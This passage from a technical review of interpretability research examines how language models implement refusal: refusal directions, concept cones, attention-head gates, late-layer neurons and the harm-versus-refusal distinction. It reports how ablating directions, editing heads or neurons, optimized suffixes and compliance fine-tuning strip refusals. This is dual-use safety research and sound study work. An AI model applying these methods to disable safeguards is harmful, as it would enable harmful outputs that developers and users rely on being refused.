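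The role of the extra directions is less clear. When Winninger added each of the top five to Qwen3-8B's activations on harmless prompts, only the first reliably caused refusals. The second caused some and then made the output incoherent, and the others did little or nothing. The extra directions may support refusal without being able to start it. Qwen3-14B doesn't fit even the multi-dimensional account well, because it still refused most requests with five directions removed. Either its refusal is spread more widely or the method missed the relevant part. This is a single-author workshop paper, and Winninger calls measurement its critical weakness, since the rates depend on which language model judges the replies and how he instructs it.

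The evidence doesn't support a general rule that larger models need more directions. One direction worked far better in Qwen2.5-7B than in Qwen3-8B, which is only slightly larger. One direction also worked well in the much larger Qwen 72B that Arditi and colleagues tested. The difference may have more to do with how developers trained Qwen3, perhaps including its training for reasoning, but no experiment has isolated the effect of training.

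An informal replication also suggests that size doesn't explain the differences between models. *Refusal Structure Across Models*, a write-up on a personal website, reports the highest rate of compliance with harmful requests achieved by removing one direction in each of seven small models. The rate was about 90% for Qwen-1.8B, but only 21% for Llama-3.2-1B and 15% for Llama-3.2-3B. It was about 80% for Llama-3.1-8B, so among these three Llama models, removing one direction worked best on the largest.

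The author also compared the directions extracted at different layers. In Qwen-1.8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the directions from later layers were nearly the same. In Llama-3.2-1B, they resembled only those from nearby layers, which the author interprets as evidence that refusal there occupies several dimensions. However, a direction's similarity to those from other layers was a poor predictor of its effect. The most effective directions in Llama-3.1-8B came from roughly the first third of the network, before the long run of layers with similar directions. The author suggests that the model computes refusal early and then carries the result forward. These findings rest on rounded figures from unreviewed work, so they are better treated as tentative evidence of a difference between Qwen and Llama than as proof of one.

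### Many directions that each work

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenge the idea that a model has only one refusal direction. They define a refusal direction by its effects. Adding more of it should steadily raise the probability of refusal, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. They search for such directions by optimisation instead of averaging.

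This search can look for a whole region of directions at once. A concept cone is the set of all positive mixtures of $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With $b_1$ = (1, 0) and $b_2$ = (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) but not (0.6, −0.8), whose negative $b_2$ component would work against refusal. Every direction in the cone is meant to control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. But as they added dimensions, more of the directions they sampled had only a weak effect, especially in the smaller models.

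A cone contains many refusal directions, so none is unique, but removing a single one is often enough to stop refusals. This is the reverse of redundancy. In the earlier example with components A and B, the model still refused after losing either one, because the remaining score of 3 was above its threshold of 2. With a threshold of 5, losing either one would make it answer. The cones look more like the high-threshold case and Qwen3-8B more like the low-threshold one, so "multi-dimensional refusal" can refer to two quite different arrangements.

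Finding five perpendicular directions does not show that a model has five separate mechanisms. Later layers compute new values from whatever remains in the residual stream, so removing one direction early on can weaken another that is perpendicular to it. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B, where removing either a difference-of-means direction or one perpendicular to it weakened the other. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

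Several directions trained towards this condition still affected refusal more than random directions did, although each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as more of them were removed together, and removing four had a larger effect than removing the difference-of-means direction. Combining difference-of-means directions from several layers brought no such gain. This is the best evidence in the study that refusal has more than one source.

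The main reason for doubt is that an optimiser working in thousands of dimensions may find ways to block refusal that the model never uses. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. To check whether text can affect one of the independent directions, they optimised suffixes to suppress it. The suffixes did suppress it, and they led to harmful answers 36% of the time. This shows that some text can affect the direction, but because the suffixes were built to do so, it is little evidence about whether ordinary requests do.

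### Curved boundaries

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that refusal is nonlinear. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through six small Llama, Qwen and Bloom models and compressed the activations with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. PCA keeps the straight directions in which the data vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP can bend the space to keep similar points together. The researchers scored the separation between the two groups of prompts from 0 for complete overlap to −1 for very strong separation. For Qwen2-1.5B, the best score was −0.44 with PCA and −0.89 with UMAP, and the nonlinear methods also separated the groups better in the other five models.

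This doesn't show that a single direction would fail. PCA looks for the direction of greatest variation, which needn't be the one that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, so it may miss a straight boundary between them. UMAP and t-SNE tend to draw tight clusters because they are designed to keep neighbouring points together. Hildebrandt and colleagues sorted the prompts by harmfulness, not by whether the model refused them, and they didn't change any activations. In Qwen2-0.5B, PCA separated the prompts best in the first layer, where the difference is probably mostly in wording. The study is good evidence that the two kinds of prompt form complicated shapes in activation space, but it doesn't show whether refusal depends on those shapes.

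### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests that are harmless but impossible, incomplete or mistaken about what a language model is. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, unanswerable questions and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4–0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for unsafe or inappropriate content were more similar to one another than to those for impossible or incomplete requests.

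The directions nevertheless act much like a single control when used for steering. The test set had 200 prompts, half of which called for refusal, and the unmodified model refused half of each kind. At the strength reported for Gemma, every one of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on prompts that called for refusal and at least 93% on those that didn't. The style of refusal varied with the direction. A direction from requests that treat the model as human made the model stress that it was not a person, and one from incomplete requests produced short statements of confusion.

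The directions agree partly because they were applied strongly, and once a model refuses almost everything, differences between directions are hard to see. Joad and colleagues also tested weaker settings and found the same general trade-off, though the directions for impossible or incomplete requests took effect somewhat more gradually. In one clear exception, the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen-7B's refusal rate unchanged at 50%.

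Removing the directions gave different results. Removing the general safety direction turned only 2% of refusals into answers in Gemma, 13% in Qwen and 14% in Llama 3. Removing a direction averaged over prompts from all 11 categories turned 81%, 87% and 70%. So removing one direction was enough to turn most refusals into answers, provided the researchers estimated it from a broad mixture of prompts. This may help explain the results of Arditi and colleagues, who also drew their harmful prompts from several collections.

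Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures unless those figures come from a different mix of prompts. They used only 32 prompts on each side to estimate a direction, so some of the single-category directions may be noisy.

They explain the shared control using sparse autoencoders, which they had only for Gemma and Llama. A small core of features was active across the categories, while a larger number were active in only one or a few. When they rebuilt each category's direction from its refusal features, the cosine similarity with the original was typically 0.85–0.97. On this view, the 11 directions are different mixtures of partly shared features. Adding any of them strengthens the shared core, while the other features in the mixture affect how the model words its refusal.

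### Can refusal change without other damage?

To look for side effects, Arditi and colleagues made the removal permanent and ran the altered models on standard benchmarks. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores changed by at most 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and at most 1.5 on school mathematics problems, and some scores went up. Refusal of harmful requests therefore doesn't share much with these abilities.

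TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, was the exception, with scores falling by 1.0–3.5 points in all five of these models. Some of its questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and a good answer to these often resembles a refusal. The drop could therefore mean that the models became less truthful or that they stopped declining to endorse false claims.

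Some of this damage comes from how researchers estimate the direction. In the seven models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested, removing a difference-of-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0–8.3 points. They also optimised a direction of their own, with a penalty for altering replies to harmless prompts. Removing that direction lowered scores by 1.8–4.4 points and was about as effective at removing refusals. The difference of means evidently captures other differences between harmful and harmless prompts, and removing it removes those as well. In many Qwen 2.5 models, most candidate directions were unusable because their side effects were too large.

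Qwen3-8B kept its MMLU score after Winninger removed several directions, but Qwen3-14B's score dropped, and he has no explanation. The intervention harmed Qwen3-14B's general ability while leaving most refusals in place, which is the opposite of what we would expect if refusal had a separable mechanism.

Removing the direction is also an easier test to pass than adding it. In experiments by Joad and colleagues, adding a direction raised refusals of harmless prompts almost as fast as refusals of harmful ones. Steering with the direction as a remedy can therefore make a model refuse more often, but it doesn't make the model better at telling which requests to refuse.

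### Is refusal distinct from recognising harm?

Contrasting harmful with harmless prompts can't separate refusal from harmfulness, because a well-trained chat model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones. The difference of means therefore captures both. Arditi and colleagues concede that their "refusal direction" might actually represent harm or danger.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues computed a direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and one for refusal at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions averaged about 0.1. For comparison, the average cosine with the refusal direction was 0.57 for the activations of refused prompts and −0.14 for those of answered prompts.

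The template tokens that follow the request contribute to refusal. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2. Part of the refusal signal therefore forms at those tokens, after the model has read the whole request, but much of it doesn't depend on them.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals of up to 94% of harmless requests, close to the 100% for the refusal direction. It was much less effective in Qwen2 and Llama 2. Counting each model's refusals would not reveal this difference.

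The main causal evidence for a distinction between harmfulness and refusal is the experiment described earlier, in which adding the harmfulness direction, but not the refusal direction, tended to change a model's answer about whether a harmless prompt could cause harm. But the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No", and "No" is also a word used to refuse. If the refusal direction simply favours such words, adding it would keep the answer at "No" even if the model's assessment of harm changed. Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless prompts tended to produce "Certainly", which supports this reading. The experiment therefore shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged.

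The models' mistakes provide another check. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the harmfulness signal and applied it to harmless requests that the models had refused. It rated 100% of these as harmless in Llama 2, 92% in Qwen2 and 79% in Llama 3, which agrees with the earlier clustering result for over-refusal. Among harmful requests that the models had answered, the classifier detected harm in 94% for Llama 2 but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. In those two models, many missed refusals may be failures to recognise harm, although a better classifier might detect more of it.

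Further training can also stop a model from refusing requests it still recognises as harmful. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50–400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model then answered new harmful requests too, but its harmfulness signal barely changed. They report that the refusal representation was similarly stable. The stable harmfulness signal supports the distinction between recognising harm and refusing, but the stable refusal representation complicates the single-direction account. If the activations still point towards refusal and the model answers anyway, the fine-tuning must have changed something later in the computation.

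### What would confirm or refute it

For a particular model, each of the three claims has its own test.

| Claim | Supporting result | Contrary result |
|---|---|---|
| One direction is enough | Removing it stops refusals of new kinds of harmful request, and adding it produces complete refusals; random directions do neither | Every way of extracting a single direction has a weak effect, but removing several together works |
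| Other abilities survive | Replies to harmless prompts stay the same, including on sensitive topics | Accuracy or coherence falls at the strength needed to change refusal |
| Refusal is distinct from recognising harm | Removing the direction changes replies but not the model's assessment of harm, in a test where neither answer is a refusing word | The assessment of harm changes along with the replies |

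System prompts belong in the first of these tests too, since Llama-2 would pass without one and largely fail with its default.

A positive result is easier to interpret than a negative one. If removing a direction does little, the model may have a different mechanism, or the researcher may have estimated the direction badly. In Gemma-2-9B, Joad and colleagues found that the general safety direction changed 2% of refusals, while the mixed direction changed 81%. If they had tried only the general safety direction, they would have come close to rejecting the single-direction account. A convincing refutation therefore needs several extraction methods, a broad mixture of prompts and a random control. The evidence from Qwen3-8B comes closest to meeting that standard. The case against a single direction in Llama-3.2-1B is weaker because it rests on one informal experiment that used one extraction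 method.

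## Refusal gated by attention heads

A refusal direction describes the activations of a model that is about to refuse, but it does not identify which components produce them. According to the attention-gate account, a gate head produces them by triggering later amplifier heads. The most detailed evidence comes from Frank's work on routing, which examines three models closely and screens nine more.

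### Gates, amplifiers and carriers

Frank assigns roles to heads according to the tests they pass, chiefly the interchange test between a sensitive prompt and a matched control.

| Role | Share of the final score it writes | Control activation copied into the sensitive run | Sensitive activation copied into the control run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Usually small | Weakens refusal | Pushes towards refusal |
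| Amplifier | Often larger | Weakens refusal | Has little effect |
| Carrier | Large | Any result | Any result |

An amplifier that writes much of the score directly is also a carrier. The interchange result only identifies candidate amplifiers, so Frank also checks whether each candidate's contribution falls when he removes the gate.

A gate can control refusal while writing under 1% of the final score because later heads may respond to a signal that has nothing to do with refusing words. Let $g$ be the vector that the gate adds to the residual stream and $u$, as before, the direction from complying to refusing words. Suppose that later head $j$ responds to whatever lies along a direction $k_j$ by adding a vector $v_j$ in proportion. Ignoring normalisation and any interaction between the later heads, the gate's total effect on the refusal logit gap is

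$$u\cdot g \;+\; \sum_j (k_j\cdot g)\,(u\cdot v_j)$$

Direct logit attribution counts only the first term as the gate's contribution, and that term is close to zero if $g$ is nearly perpendicular to $u$, even when the sum is large.

In a hypothetical case, the gate adds 0.04 to the gap and six amplifiers add 0.8 each, for a total of 4.84. The gate's share is 0.8%. If the amplifiers get all their signal from the gate, removing it reduces the gap to 0. If each gets only a tenth of its signal from the gate, the gap falls to 4.32, a drop of 11%. Attribution gives the gate the same 0.8% in both cases, so only an intervention can tell them apart.

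### Finding the gate in Qwen3-8B

Frank's main case in Qwen3-8B is political censorship. His largest set has 120 pairs of questions, eight pairs on each of 15 topics that are politically sensitive in China. In one pair, one question is about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the other is about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year.

Frank first screens all 1,152 heads by direct logit attribution. For each head, he measures how much it favours refusing words over the first word of the model's answer to the control question, and compares the results for the two questions. The largest contributions come from heads deep in the network. Head 17 of layer 17, or L17.H17, ranks only between 277th and 314th under four closely related versions of the measure.

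In the second step, Frank edits heads one at a time. Frank finds the direction in a head's activation that best matches the model's detection signal and subtracts five times the activation's component along it. Ordinary ablation would subtract the component once, removing it, whereas this edit reverses the component and makes it four times as large. To score the edit, Frank has the model write a short answer to the control question, then measures the loss of that answer (its average negative log-probability per token) when it follows the sensitive question. A lower loss means the model treats the sensitive question more like the control. The strongest head by this measure is L22.H7, in a later layer than L17.H17.

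The third step applies the interchange test to the ten heads that ranked highest in the second. Write $\ell(s)$ and $\ell(c)$ for the loss of the control answer after the sensitive and the control question, and $h \leftarrow c$ for copying head $h$'s activation from the control run. Then

$$G = \ell(s) - \ell(c), \qquad N = \ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c), \qquad S = \ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)$$

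Frank averages each quantity over the pairs and reports necessity $N$ and sufficiency $S$ as shares of the gap $G$. If the loss were 3.00 after the sensitive question and 1.00 after the control, the gap would be 2.00. A swap that lowered the first loss to 2.98 would give a necessity of 1%.

L17.H17, the head with the 1.1% necessity mentioned earlier, ranked first among the ten heads tested by interchange. To check that the result wasn't chance, Frank randomly flipped the signs of the effects for each pair 10,000 times, and no draw produced a joint effect as large as the observed one. But he tested only ten heads, and a stronger trigger may be among the other 1,142. In a later, separate screen, the top-ranked head was one in layer 31 that he had never put through the interchange test.

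Finally, Frank set L17.H17's output to zero and measured the direct contributions of six later heads in layers 22 and 23. Five contributions fell by 0.002 to 0.028 logits, although two of these falls were barely distinguishable from zero. The sixth rose by 0.018 logits, offsetting almost a third of the combined fall.

On 20 pairs, removing the gate reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average. Removing a random head at a similar depth reduced them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most, across ten such heads. The gate therefore had a larger effect than any of the random heads, but removing a random head produced over a third of that effect on average.

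The same analysis gave less consistent results in the other two models. In Phi-4-mini, when Frank removed the gate, three of five later heads clearly fell and a fourth may have fallen, but the head he considers the top amplifier rose. In Gemma-2-2B, two of three fell.

A rise could mean that the head never depended on the gate, or that it was compensating for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one layer of attention heads, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that such compensation is common among heads in later layers but incomplete.

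### What happens to the replies

All these measurements concern losses and internal contributions, so they don't establish that the gate changes what the model writes. For the political questions in Qwen3-8B, it isn't clear that the gate mainly controls refusal. Automated judges classed only 9 of the model's 120 replies as refusals, and 8 of those were about Tiananmen. Most of the other replies were factual or slanted answers. Two people who read the replies from a separate run counted 22 and 44 refusals, both well under half. L17.H17 may influence how the model treats sensitive topics in general, with refusal as one of several outcomes.

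The measure also picks up differences in subject. A sentence about the Berlin Wall is an unlikely answer to a question about Tiananmen Square, even from an uncensored model. So part of the gap $G$ is unrelated to policy, and 1.1% may understate the gate's share of the policy-related part. The swapped activation may also carry some of the difference in subject, which would make the gate look more important than it is.

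The evidence about replies is better for Phi-4-mini, because Frank tested it on harmful requests and had people label the results without knowing which heads he had edited.

| Heads edited in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| Mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

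Editing the gate barely changed the replies, while editing ten heads in different layers removed most refusals. Refusal in this model therefore depends on attention heads, but control is spread over a group of them. Editing more heads does not necessarily have a larger effect, since the group of 26 had a smaller effect than the group of ten.

None of the conditions used ten random heads from the same layers as a control, and the labels record only whether the model refused, so a garbled reply would count the same as a helpful one. In Gemma-2-2B, a similar edit to a group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30, by an automated count. Removing the gate there weakened two later heads, but this evidently didn't change the replies.

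Frank describes the gate as a trigger, not a self-contained mechanism. It needs input from earlier layers, fails when the detection signal does not form, and works alongside the feed-forward layers. In Qwen3-8B, swapping the activations of the most important feed-forward layers moved an internal measure of political sensitivity by 5.2–8.7 units on average, against about 2 for the gate. A whole layer, with its thousands of neurons, should have more effect than one head, but the comparison still shows that not everything passes through L17.H17.

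### Twelve models and the effect of scale

Frank also screened nine other models for candidate gates, but did not run the knockout on them or check their replies. Including the original three, the twelve models came from six developers and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. The necessity of each model's best candidate ranged from 1.0% in Mistral-7B to 8.4% in Gemma-2-2B.

Four pairs of models in this set share a generation but differ in size. For each, the table shows how much the strongest single-head edit reduces the loss and gives the results for the best interchange candidate. Depth is the candidate's position in the network, where 100% is the end.

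| Models | Strongest single-head edit | Candidate's necessity | Candidate's depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 and 0.129 | 8.4% and 1.9% | 50% and 90% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 and 0.083 | 3.4% and 2.6% | 33% and 79% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 and 0.105 | 1.1% and 3.2% | 47% and 88% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 and 0.016 | 2.4% and 1.3% | 89% and 99% |

Editing a single head had less effect in the larger model of every pair. The effect shrank most in Qwen2.5, by a factor of about 57, while the candidate's necessity fell by less than half. In Qwen3, necessity rose. A researcher who tested a large model only by editing single heads could conclude that no head matters, whereas interchange would still find a candidate.

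Two problems weaken this contrast. Necessity is a share of each model's own gap, whereas the effect of the edit is an absolute reduction in loss, so we can't compare the two declines directly. More seriously, the screen always produces a candidate, because it selects whichever tested head has the largest sum of necessity and sufficiency without requiring both to be positive. In Llama-3.3-70B, the selected head had slightly negative sufficiency, so it doesn't meet the definition of a gate.

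Three of the candidates are also too late in their models to be gates in the sense that L17.H17 might be. The selected head in Qwen2.5-72B is in the last of 80 layers, and the candidates in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B are also in the last layer, so there are no later heads for them to trigger. In all four pairs, the larger model's candidate is deeper relative to its number of layers, which may mean that as models get larger, the screen increasingly finds heads that help write the output. Llama-3.2-3B's candidate also changed when Frank went from 16 pairs of prompts to 120.

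The screen shows that single heads have small, measurable effects in many models. The evidence for a gate that triggers later heads still comes from one author's work on Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B.

### Safety heads in Llama 2

Researchers had linked refusal to a few attention heads before this work. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B's chat model one at a time. Most made no difference when disabled, but a few substantially increased the rate of harmful answers, and these were largely the same heads on two sets of harmful requests. The most important head was in layer 2.

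When Zhou and colleagues disabled the head that their method ranked highest, the rate of harmful answers rose by 58 percentage points on one set of requests and 63 on the other, far more than Frank found for any one head. Disabling three heads raised the rate by 68 and 72 points. Disabling more than three tended to produce nonsense.

However, the result depends heavily on how one disables a head. Zhou and colleagues got these figures by flattening the head's attention so that it drew equally on every earlier token. When they instead shrank a head's output almost to nothing, the rate rose or fell by only a point.

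Zhou and colleagues conclude that the head extracts harmful features from the request, which a flattened head can't do. But the model still refused when the head had almost no output, and in that state the head can't pass on those features either. Flattening replaces the head's usual output with an average over the whole prompt, and this unusual input may disrupt later layers. A backup that takes over when the head's output is nearly absent, but not when it is misleading, could also explain the difference. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because the two methods picked out almost entirely different heads. When Zhou and colleagues chose heads separately for each request, shrinking the output of three heads did raise the rate by 32 and 41 points.

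Zhou and colleagues ranked attention heads in Llama 2 by how much the model's output or its final-layer activations changed, and didn't test whether one head triggers another. Their results support the claim that some heads matter to refusal, but don't show that these heads are gates.

They also found that putting the base model's attention weights back into the chat model left it almost as safe as before. This suggests that the useful behaviour of these heads comes largely from pretraining. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that the largest changes in post-training were all in the attention weights.

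Developers may be able to change a model's reliance on a few attention heads for refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) treats this reliance as a weakness and proposes attention head-level dropout, a training method intended to spread safety over more heads. If training can do this, there is no reason to expect a few heads to gate refusal in every model.

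### Groups of heads in other models

The best independent support for a path from detecting heads to refusing heads comes from *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026), which tested many heads together. The paper studied six models using pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as instructions for making a "bomb" or a "model". It classed a head as a detection head if it attended much more to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement, and as a refusal head if its output during the reply pointed strongly along a refusal direction.

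They then swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the two runs and measured the change in the refusal heads' contribution. In five models, putting the harmless outputs into the harmful run closed 20–35% of the gap in that contribution, and the reverse swap closed 39–71%. Detection heads therefore influence refusal heads. The first effect is smaller, as one would expect if other components also pass on the signal and sustain refusal when these heads don't.

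These percentages are much higher than Frank's, but the two sets aren't directly comparable, because Chu and colleagues swapped a whole group of heads and measured the response of other heads, while Frank swapped one head and measured the model's predictions. Chu and colleagues also selected the refusal heads from activations during the reply, so some of these heads may reflect a refusal already in progress. Here too, attention is only part of the path, since in a separate test, zeroing feed-forward neurons that they linked to safety weakened the refusal heads even more than zeroing the detection heads did.

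Llama-3-8B was the exception among the six models. The first swap closed 0.7% of the gap, and the reverse swap closed 18.2%. Yet doubling the output of its detection heads raised the share of safe replies to requests with adversarial suffixes from 72% to 97%. The detection heads in this model probably affect replies largely without going through the refusal heads.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found no clear gate in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B either. They copied one head's output at a time from a prompt the model answered into one it refused. The most influential heads, all in the last few layers, reversed 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests. None of the 15 heads they list reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues conclude that refusal is distributed over many heads and layers.

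This is weaker evidence against a gate than it appears. With only ten harmful requests, a head that reverses one refusal in ten on average would show no effect about a third of the time. Maskey and colleagues also swapped activations only at the last token, while Frank swapped them throughout the prompt. And they counted only a complete change of decision, a criterion that Frank's gate in Phi-4-mini would nearly fail too. But Frank's own candidates in two other Llama 3 models were poor, and together these results make the case for a gate weakest in the Llama 3 family.

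### How to tell whether a model has a gate

To confirm a gate in a given model, a researcher would need to choose the candidate head on one set of prompts and show on another that it passes the interchange test in both directions. The head must come before the heads it supposedly triggers, and removing it should weaken them clearly more than removing random heads at the same depth. The search should also cover all heads, at least approximately, because the best of ten candidates may not be the best in the model.

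Linking the gate to the reply is harder. One could remove the gate and then restore the later heads' normal activations. Refusal should recover if the gate works through those heads rather than by another route. As usual, the test should include random groups of heads and harmless prompts, and people should read the complete replies.

The evidence would count against a gate if the best candidate lay in the last layer or failed the sufficiency test, or if removing it left the supposed amplifiers unaffected. So would finding what *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) calls an MLP-dominant refusal circuit, in which the causally important components are feed-forward blocks rather than attention heads. To find such a circuit, the paper first swaps whole layers between harmful and harmless runs, then tests the feed-forward blocks and leading heads within the layers that matter most.

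Before concluding that attention heads don't gate refusal, the researcher would also have to edit groups of heads across layers, as Frank did in Phi-4-mini. If the model still refused, and these edits affected later heads no more than random edits did, its refusal would be unlikely to begin in attention heads.

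## Refusal written or suppressed in the late layers

If a model's refusal doesn't begin in its attention heads, the next place to look is the feed-forward layers near the end of the network. Many studies call some part of refusal "late", but they use the word for four different claims.

| Claim | Where "late" is | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Late writing | Layers near the output | They raise the scores of refusing words |
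| Late suppression | Layers near the output | They lower the scores of complying words |
| Late gating | Layers near the output | They pass on or block a refusal that earlier layers computed |
| Late loss | Tokens near the end of the model's reasoning | A signal towards refusal disappears |

Writing, suppression and gating happen across a model's layers, while loss happens across positions in the text. The two dimensions are separate because the model runs through all its layers at every token.

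### Which late components write the refusal

Late writing is the easiest of these claims to support, because the model computes its output scores from the last layer, and some component near that layer will usually raise the scores of refusal words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* tracks the word "sorry" through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B in 17 refusals. The word was never the top prediction before layer 22, but by layer 23 it was in all 17. However, much earlier layers may already determine that the model will refuse, in a form that the output matrix can't yet turn into words.

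Feed-forward layers seem to write most of the refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) adds up how much each type of component pushes the output towards refusing words over complying ones. Feed-forward layers contributed more than attention in 11 of 12 configurations. In all 12, they contributed more in the chat model than in its base model, so post-training had increased their contribution.

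Late components can also offset one another. Kompella and Mahajan estimate that in the last layer of Sarvam-30B, the feed-forward experts raised the refusing score by 9.5 while attention lowered it by 8.9. They multiplied each component's output by the score's sensitivity to it, which is only an approximation when the changes are large. If the estimates are roughly right, these two large effects nearly cancel, and the layer changes the score very little.

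The weights that matter most for refusal may lie in the middle of the network rather than in the late layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplants weights to see which ones transfer refusal. In both model families it tested, these were mainly feed-forward weights in layers 8–11. Refusal could still be written late, since a middle layer can compute something that a later one turns into words, but a late layer that writes the refusal isn't necessarily its source.

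### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

The most detailed case for late writing and late suppression comes from the work of Liu and colleagues on Qwen3-4B. They ran 16 harmful prompts twice, once as written and once with a small surface change, and gave each feed-forward neuron $n$ a signed importance:

$$I_n = c_n\,\Delta a_n, \qquad c_n = u\cdot w_n$$

Here $\Delta a_n$ is the change in the neuron's activation between the two runs, $w_n$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, and $u$ is again the direction from complying to refusing words. The coupling $c_n$ is therefore how much one unit of activation changes the refusal logit gap. If a neuron has a coupling of 0.5 and its activation falls from 4 to 1, its importance is −1.5, so the surface change lowered the gap by 1.5 through that neuron. A neuron's importance is zero if its activation doesn't change or has no effect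 on the gap.

The 50 late neurons mentioned earlier are those with the largest absolute importance. Liu and colleagues place them in layers 29–35, though their list of the top 20 includes two in layer 28. Removing all 50 lowered the refusal logit gap by 64%, whereas removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 harmful prompts that the researchers hadn't used to choose the neurons, removing the chosen 50 lowered the gap by 57%.

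They also tested whether the neurons could start a refusal. When they copied the 50 activations from a harmful prompt into a harmless one, the model refused all six harmless prompts they tried.

The neurons appear to act on the output fairly independently. The sum of their separate contributions predicted the effect of removing all 50 to within 4%. An attention gate's influence, by contrast, depends on how later heads process its signal.

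The number of neurons that matter is less clear. On the 200 new prompts, removing the top ten lowered the gap by only 1.8%, while a separate comparison in the same paper gives 56%. The evidence is much more consistent for the group of 50 than for any smaller group.

### Does the group suppress compliance?

Liu and colleagues call the 22 neurons that they say promote refusal "gatekeepers", and the 28 that they say suppress compliance "amplifiers". The labels depend only on the sign of the coupling, which is positive for gatekeepers and negative for amplifiers. They are unrelated to the gate and amplifier heads of the previous section.

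A neuron with a negative coupling can support refusal because activations in this network can be negative too, and a negative activation times a negative coupling raises the gap. But the sign doesn't indicate which group of words the neuron affects. In the invented cases below, each neuron raises the gap by 2.

| Coupling | Effect of one unit of activation | Activation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
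| +0.5 | Refusing words +0.5 | 4 | Refusing words rise by 2 |
| +0.5 | Complying words −0.5 | 4 | Complying words fall by 2 |
| −0.5 | Refusing words −0.5 | −4 | Refusing words rise by 2 |
| −0.5 | Complying words +0.5 | −4 | Complying words fall by 2 |

Both signs are compatible with either kind of effect, so the split of 22 to 28 doesn't establish that any neuron suppresses compliance. Finding out would require reporting the neurons' effects on refusing and complying words separately. The experiments convincingly support the weaker claim that the group controls the difference between the two scores.

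### Twelve of 14 prompts, or three of 520?

Two results in the paper seem to contradict each other. The unmodified model refused 14 of the 16 prompts used to find the neurons, and Liu and colleagues counted 12 of those 14 as switching to compliance after the removal. But on 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, they classed only three of the altered model's replies as harmful compliance.

In the large test, where replies were sorted by content, 296 of the 520 replies (57%) changed from a stock refusal to a warning after the removal. Instead of "I'm unable to assist with that request", the model would write, for example, that hacking into a computer is illegal and describe the legal consequences. Another 96 replies (18%) were unclear.

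The small test records only whether a prompt the model used to refuse now gets a compliant reply, judged on the first 60 tokens. The paper doesn't define compliance for this test. If any reply without a refusal phrase counts as compliant, a warning counts too, and the two results agree. In the small test, 12 of 14 prompts (86%) flipped, and in the large one, about 80% of the 520 replies changed format. So the small test probably measures how often the stock refusal disappears, and the large one how often the model goes on to help.

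The refusal logit gap has the same limitation. Removing the neurons reduced the gap by half to two-thirds but left it positive on average, and a positive gap is supposed to predict refusal. The altered replies often opened with words like "Hacking" or "Creating", which are on neither list. The lead of "I" over "Sure" had shrunk enough for another word to score higher than both.

If the 50 neurons mainly suppressed "Sure", we would expect the model to produce "Sure" once they were removed. It mostly produced warnings instead, which fits better with the neurons having promoted refusal words, although other components may also have been suppressing "Sure".

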